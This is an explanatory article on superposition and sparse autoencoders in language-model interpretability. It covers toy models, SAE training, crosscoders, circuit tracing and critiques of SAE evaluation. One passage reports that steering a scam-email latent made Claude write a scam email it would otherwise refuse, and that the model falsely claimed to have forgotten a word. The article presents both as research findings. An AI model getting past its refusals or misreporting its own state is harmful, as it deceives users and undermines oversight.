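# Superposition and sparse autoencoders in mechanistic interpretability

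## What is superposition, and why would a network use it?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by finding the internal parts responsible for an output and tracing how they combine to produce it. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of activity. If this is right, inspecting neurons one at a time will mislead researchers, and they need another way to find the concepts. For some years after 2022, they favoured the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal activity of the one under study.

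Large language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A list of 1,000 numbers can be treated as an arrow, or vector, in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and most of the theory of superposition is geometry in such spaces. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its results to. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a single number by applying a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Vision networks have similar neurons.

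Some neurons respond to one thing and are called monosemantic, while others respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found some neurons that detect curves at a particular angle and others that detect dogs' heads. They also discussed a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until a neuron fires strongly, produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle feature that they share. Polysemantic neurons undermine the plan of understanding a network by reading its weights, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

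Olah and colleagues also named superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, they found the car signal spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They interpreted this as a way of saving neurons, an interpretation that Cammarata rejected six years later in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Olah and colleagues argued that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

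### Directions and sparsity

The hypothesis rests on two assumptions. One, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that features, meaning the concepts or properties the model represents, correspond to directions in activation space. If "French text" and "legal text" are features, each has its own direction, and the activation for a French contract contains the sum of the two, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Another argument is that directions are easy for the network to use. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated format would take several layers to decode.

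The other assumption is sparsity, which means that few of the features a network could represent are active at once. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph contain no dog.

Both assumptions come from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic-led paper that turned the idea into a theory. They admit that "feature" is hard to define. Their working definition, which they concede is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

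Given the two assumptions, the geometry of high-dimensional space makes superposition plausible. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore fit in far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where an active feature makes every feature that overlaps with it look slightly active too.

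### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented data for which they did. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes *x* into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the model assigns to one feature. To read that feature back, the model takes the dot product of *h* with the same direction, adds a bias *b* and sets anything negative to zero. Training chooses W and *b* to minimise the squared error, summed over inputs and features, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

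L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature helps with the task. For example, a network that classifies dog breeds benefits a lot from detecting floppy ears and little from detecting many other features.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. For a closely related linear model the loss takes the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the left-hand sum shrinks as the model represents more features and the right-hand sum grows whenever two directions overlap. In a linear model the penalty for overlap always cancels the gain, so the model keeps the *m* most important features and drops the others. The ReLU changes the bargain. If two directions point away from each other, one active feature pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU erases the error. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

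A model with two equally important features and only one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the biases are zero. The model can drop one feature, which gives an average squared error of 1/3 whenever that feature is active, or p/3 overall. It can also represent both features by pointing them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. A feature that is active alone is then recovered perfectly. When both are active, they partly cancel and the expected error is again 1/3, but this happens only with probability p², so the overall error is p²/3. At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension therefore gives a twentieth of the error of dropping a feature, while at p = 1 the two errors are equal.

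Which features the network represents depends on their importance. By the same arithmetic, with p = 0.05, sharing gives the lower loss until the extra feature's importance falls below about 2.6 per cent of the other's. Below that, leaving the extra feature out gives the lower loss, so its weight jumps from −1 to 0. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they saw much the same boundaries when they trained small models across a grid of sparsities and importances. But in a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, ignoring biases, and found that the best weights change smoothly over part of the range.

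Larger models followed the same pattern. With 20 features of declining importance and five dimensions, the model trained on dense data represented only the five most important features. On sparser data, it also represented some of the less important features, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. On very sparse data, it put every feature in superposition.

When the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition* trained models to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups with regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In an opposite pair, each feature gets half a dimension. The packing problem resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another will settle on a sphere. Correlations between features change the arrangement. Features that tend to occur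 together take perpendicular directions if there is room, and features that never occur together tend to end up opposite each other. The researchers thought the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their set-up.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model on five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, with a slight negative bias. Take arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order round the circle, and set every bias to −0.31. Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and arrows two places apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. If an active feature has the value 1, the model reads out the following:

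| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it without interference but at slightly reduced strength. The bias exactly cancels the 0.31 that leaks into each neighbour, but it also subtracts 0.31 from the active feature's own reading. A trained model partly makes up for this by lengthening the arrows. When two neighbouring features are active together, the model recovers both, because each adds about as much to the other's reading as the bias removes.

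The model fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each lowers the other's output by 0.81, so both disappear from the output. Their sum points along the arrow for feature 2, which lies between them, so the model outputs feature 2 even though it is absent.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five features is independently active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active on about 2 per cent of inputs, and only some of those combinations fail. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81 per cent of inputs, which makes the pentagon useless.

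### Computing as well as storing

The model so far only stores features and reads them back. A real network also has to compute with them, and whether it can do so while they remain in superposition is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The natural solution uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with six neurons and three features learned this solution. They then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons. On dense data, each neuron responded to one feature. As the features became sparser, the neurons responded to more of them. When each feature was active on one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network could still approximate the absolute values.

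A network can do some computation in superposition, but this takes more width than storage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about families of sparse true-or-false tasks. The proof shows that a fixed-depth network able to compute every task in such a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Even for storage, capacity depends on how the features are read. A single linear map that has to recover every possible combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that would account for the activation, needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. The number of features that could fit in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how many the next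 layer could use.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, though people often use the terms as synonyms. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, each with its own direction, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features can have directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap, and a rotation would align each feature with its own neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and the ability to read the features back, without reference to neurons.

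We should expect such rotations in the residual stream because nothing there singles out the individual coordinates. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model the same. In neurons, the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives training some reason to line features up with them, though it may not do so. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, points to noise during training as another possible cause. Dropout, for example, switches off units at random, which may favour spreading a feature over several neurons so that it survives the loss of one.

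These alternatives limit what the toy model can establish. It shows that superposition is more than a mathematical possibility and can arise through ordinary training, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced its basic results. But the experimenters supplied the sparse features, made them outnumber the dimensions and rewarded the model for preserving them. The results don't establish whether the same conditions hold in large models, or whether they would have the same effect there. The paper's main evidence that large models are similar is that real networks, like the toy ones, contain both neurons that represent a single feature and polysemantic ones, and that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Other causes of polysemanticity could produce much of the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues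 wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they listed a statistical test for superposition among the open problems.

### From superposition to dictionary learning

They nevertheless concluded that if superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, building models without it would probably hurt performance. The alternative was to leave the model as it was and find its feature directions after training.

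Mathematicians and neuroscientists already called that task sparse coding or dictionary learning. Given a large collection of activations, the goal is to find a "dictionary" of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, such that each activation is close to a sum of just a few of them. If features are directions and few are active at once, a good dictionary might consist of the model's own features. Even then, the procedure does not reveal how many features to look for. Applying it to a large language model was also a daunting engineering problem. Elhage and colleagues expected a table of activations covering millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer it described.

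## How does a sparse autoencoder extract features, and what has it found?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), that layer is usually larger than the input, but only a few of its units are active at once. Each unit, called a latent, has its own direction in the activation space of the language model under study. Researchers hope these directions will match the model's features.

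This is a fairly weak form of dictionary learning, because stronger algorithms run a separate search for the best few directions for every activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic methods before settling on the SAE. They chose it because it can handle billions of activations and because it resembles a layer of the language model. That resemblance means it should be about as good as the model at reading features out of superposition, whereas a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read.

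### The method step by step

Researchers run the language model over a large body of text and save the activations from one layer. The SAE then processes each activation *x* separately, in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline b_dec from the activation, takes the dot product of the difference with each latent's row of W_enc, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. This resembles the toy model's readout, and a negative bias again removes weak interference. The output *f* is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activation.

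Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction and the penalty rewards using few latents, with λ setting the balance between them. The directions have to stay at a fixed length, usually 1, or the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking *f* and lengthening the directions to compensate. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

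The latents of a trained SAE come without labels. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description, such as "apostrophes". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict how strongly the latent will activate on other passages, and researchers calculate the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations.

Even an accurate description of when a latent fires doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers test that by ablation, setting the latent to zero, and by steering, setting it to an unusually high or low value. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so a sensible effect on the output is additional evidence. The edit should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah,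 Danilov and colleagues (2026), gives the formula x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f), which adds only the change in the latents to the original activation. Substituting the whole reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty depends on how large the latents' values are as well as how many are active, and this distorts them. Suppose that one latent, with a direction of length 1, accounts for an activation exactly when its value is 2, and that λ = 0.4. The loss is

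(2 − f)² + 0.4f

At f = 2 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.8. At f = 1.8 the squared error rises to 0.04 but the penalty falls to 0.72, giving the minimum loss of 0.76. In general, the best value for a latent active on its own is λ/2 below the true value, or zero if the true value is below λ/2. Here the reduction is 0.2, which is a tenth of a true value of 2 but half of a true value of 0.4. Lowering λ reduces this shrinkage but lets more latents become active.

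Two later designs avoid the problem by separating the choice of active latents from their values. TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to language models in 2024, keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so the latent in the example can take its true value of 2. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 2 stays at 2. Training penalises the number of active latents rather than the size of their values.

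One drawback of TopK is that it uses as many latents for a comma as for a word that carries much more meaning. A variant called BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens and fixes only the average. The choice of *k* can also greatly affect how many features TopK recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them at k = 20 but only 23.4 per cent at k = 50.

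### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

The SAEs that first drew wide attention all used the L1 penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. In the main comparison, the SAEs had twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations from them. On average, the latents scored better than the residual stream's coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard ways of splitting data into components.

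The SAE's advantage faded in later layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the final layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. They used sentences that the model has to complete with the recipient's name, such as "Alice gave a snack to". They ran the model on a version with a different recipient and copied latent values from that run into the original run. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions further towards the new name than copying the same number of principal components did.

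Bricken and colleagues published their results a few weeks later. They chose a transformer with a single layer because its latents affect the output almost linearly, which makes them easy to check. The layer had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. In a blind test, one of the researchers rated how interpretable latents and neurons were across their whole range of activity, including the weak activations where unrelated meanings tend to show up. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant he could not even guess what a typical neuron represented.

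One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired, rising from 25 per cent when the latent was barely active to 98 per cent when it was strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons would have missed the Arabic latent. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent.

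In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest, 65 per cent of the latents were "dead", never firing on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

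The best-known latent fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. It also fired, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues set the latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code. It fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Setting it high made the model invent an error message for working code, and setting it strongly negative made the model give the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

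Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to security vulnerabilities, deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. Activating a latent for scam emails made Claude write one, which it would otherwise refuse to do. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. When they activated a latent for inner conflict, the response instead included the word and said that the model could not forget it.

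These latents are less alarming than they sound. A model trained on text about treacherous robots needs some way to represent them, and a latent for deception may fire when the model processes a description of a lie as well as when it produces one. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the latents' existence, and wrote that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety. The steering results show that the latents can change the model's behaviour, often when set to several times their natural strength, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

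The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues extrapolated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with around a billion working latents. They thought finding every feature this way would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

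### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations exactly, partly because some latents are missing. The simplest measure of the error is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction doesn't explain. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this was up to 35 per cent.

A more informative test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40. Bricken and colleagues compared the damage with the effect of deleting the MLP layer's output altogether. Their main SAE did 21 per cent as much harm as deletion, which they reported as recovering 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 latents recovered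 94.5 per cent. These percentages are hard to compare between models because they depend on how harmful deletion is, and they include the contribution of latents that nobody can interpret.

The two kinds of measure can disagree because some errors affect the model's predictions more than others. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that the errors in SAE reconstructions changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did.

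### From latents to computation

Even a perfect dictionary would only list the features present at one layer, without explaining how the model computed them or what it does with them next. The most active latents are also a poor guide to these computations. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off the active latents one at a time. The latents that contributed most to the answer, Sacramento, included ones for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, which ranked only 97th and 70th by activation strength.

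A latent's label can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both appear to mean "green" and fire when the model is asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to red, but suppressing the second does not change it. The second feeds later latents for the numerical colour codes used in web design, and suppressing it does change the answer when the model is asked for the code for green.

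Tracing such connections means getting through the MLP layers, where the neurons are polysemantic. An SAE can describe the activations before and after an MLP but leaves the step between them unexplained. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with the transcoder, which encodes an MLP's input and learns to predict its output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Each latent then represents part of the MLP's computation. Its encoder direction determines what it responds to, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers measure how strongly one latent directly affects another in a later layer at the same token by multiplying the earlier latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so researchers can calculate that part of the connection from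 the weights alone.

### Crosscoders and comparing models

A feature may also persist through many layers, and separate SAEs would then find it again at each one. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which uses one set of latents for several layers and gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each layer.

The same design can compare two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it by further training. Each latent has a decoder direction for each model. If the two directions have similar lengths, both models seem to use the latent. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the latent seems to be something further training added.

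Some of these differences are artefacts of the L1 penalty, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025. With λ = 0.4, as in the shrinkage example, the penalty reduces a latent's contribution in each model by about 0.2. A concept with a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model ends up with contributions of 1.8 and 0, so it looks new in the chat model even though the base model already had it. The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones of the same total size, so the crosscoder may split a shared concept into one latent for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, made both errors much rarer.

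### Tracing one answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined transcoders with the idea of sharing latents across layers. They built a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Together, the latents stand in for all the model's MLPs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

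Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. To find out, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on the way to the answer:

1. They ran the prompt through the model and replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's latents. They copied the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original model and held them fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real MLP's, they added an "error node" to make up the difference.
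2. They calculated how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output "Austin". They then removed the nodes and connections that contributed little.
3. They read the passages that activated the remaining latents and grouped similar ones by hand, under names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
4. They followed the connections. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin". There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which suggests that the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

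The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model named something that was not a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" latents in the Dallas prompt with "California" latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

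Some of the effects on other latents were bound to agree with the graph, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at values the researchers choose. The change in the model's answer is therefore the strongest part of this evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues gave it the most weight.

The diagram is also much simpler than the graph it summarizes. In a graph for the same prompt, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists a latent labelled "capital (economics)", which fires on "capital" in passages about loans and markets, and another labelled "say 'governor'". Whoever draws the diagram has to decide whether to group these with "capital", put them in another group or leave them out. The error nodes have no interpretation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another.

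Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they wrote that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They also reported that Claude plans rhymes in advance, but they found latents for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned a rhyme or the transcoder had missed the plan.

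The Texas step does not seem to depend on the transcoder. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the same steps in another model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, using a tool that reads words directly from the residual stream. "Texas" became readable at the "Dallas" token in the early layers, and at the last token it appeared in layer 23, three layers before "Austin". Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the "Dallas" token again produced "Sacramento".

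## Are the extracted features real parts of the model?

Researchers make three different claims about latents: that people can understand what a latent responds to, that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour, and that latents are the units in which the model computes. Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet and other models supports the first two claims for many latents, but the third doesn't follow from them.

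Suppose a model reads about red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and represents colour and shape separately. Each object then activates two of the model's four features. An SAE could instead learn four latents, one for each combination, and would need only one per object, so the pressure for sparsity favours this solution. Each latent would be easy to describe, and turning up "blue circle" would make the model write about blue circles, even though the model has no separate feature for blue circles.

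Steering is also weak evidence because a direction can apparently control a behaviour without representing one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at different strengths. He also trained two directions that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. He deliberately looked for such directions, so they may be rare in ordinary use.

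The third claim also assumes that a model has a definite set of units to find. Researchers at Google DeepMind came to doubt this assumption. If such a set exists, SAEs that find it should agree with one another, but the latents SAEs learn vary with the size of the dictionary and even with their random initial weights.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. They call this feature splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured an example in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to words beginning with "a", and it fired on 88 to 99 per cent of those beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, each of these prefixes had its own latent,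 which fired on 78 to 89 per cent of the matching words. The larger SAE still had a general "a" latent, but it fired on only 24 to 39 per cent of those words.

The general latent is now misleading. It still fired on every "ah" word in the test, so "starts with a" looks like the right label, but that label omits the exceptions. This side effect is called absorption, and the training objective encourages it. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", with directions at right angles and a strength of 1 each. An SAE with a latent for each would use both on "short", with values adding up to 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the L1 penalty is 29 per cent lower, but the "starts with S" latent does not fire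 on "short". TopK creates a similar incentive, because only one latent has to be active instead of two.

Peng and colleagues' "ab" latent had this form. It pointed mainly along their best estimate of the "ab" direction (weight 0.85), but also along the "a" direction (weight 0.36).

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes the same problem in SAEs for Google's Gemma models. None of these SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Adjusting the training settings reduced absorption but did not remove it. Absorption can also be partial. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that the general latent often fires weakly while another latent makes up the difference. Someone using the general latent as a detector might get few false alarms but still miss cases that its label appears to cover.

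SAEs that differ only in their random seed also learn partly different latents. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found had a close match in a second SAE, but this is evidence about only one latent. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives consistency scores for whole dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with about 32 latents active at a time. ReLU SAEs scored 0.82 out of 1 and TopK SAEs scored 0.78. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that general latents survive, scored 0.67. Much of each dictionary recurs from one run to the next, but we can't tell which parts from a single run.

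### Trained SAEs against random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with artificial data, as in the toy model. They placed 3,200 features at random in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at once. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once.

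When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67 per cent of the variation, so an SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

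The artificial data was unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. The main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model used one active latent for every 14 dimensions. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, since TopK recovered nearly everything in the easier case.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, they compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had random latent directions that training could not change. In the second, called "soft-frozen", training could change the directions only slightly. The third had a random encoder, so chance largely determined what each latent responded to, and training could adjust only its threshold and output direction. The model was Gemma-2-2B, and each SAE had 73,728 latents.

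The researchers used standard tests. To measure interpretability, they had a language model use written descriptions of the latents to guess which passages activated them. To test probing, they picked the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified new text. To test editing, they copied latent values from one word to another. For example, a perfect edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris" would make the model place Paris in Japan but still state that Parisians speak French.

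On interpretability, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. The other results for BatchTopK were as follows:

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The handicapped SAE that did best on probing came close to the trained one (0.69 against 0.72). A different handicapped SAE did best on editing, where it matched the trained one (0.73 against 0.72). The one with fully random directions did much worse at editing. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

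"Soft-frozen" latents are also further from random than the name suggests, because they can learn a good deal about a feature. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Within that limit, it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

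These results count more against the metrics than against the SAEs. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance, so a high score doesn't prove that training found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. The results on artificial data are evidence against three of the designs. TopK did better on that data, but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its handicapped versions were again competitive, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the designs can be trusted.

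Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents responsible for most of the activity were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activity on an input. Average scores that count every latent equally give the most active ones too little weight, so they can hide this problem.

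### What larger dictionaries keep

Peng and colleagues offer the best evidence that SAEs converge on something real. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* "atoms" from a fixed dictionary. They prove that if the atoms' directions are distinct enough and the data is varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than *K* atoms at a time. Any smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least 2*K* atoms.

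The proof avoids the red square problem by assuming that the atoms' strengths vary independently. A single "red square" latent can't represent an object that is strongly red but only roughly square.

A real SAE is probably much smaller than the full dictionary. Peng and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a small dictionary that reconstructs activations about as well as possible will contain the most common atoms. By analogy, someone who passes a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the whole scene, but they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would take no more vocabulary and would be shorter to use. If the theory is right, larger dictionaries should keep the common latents of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

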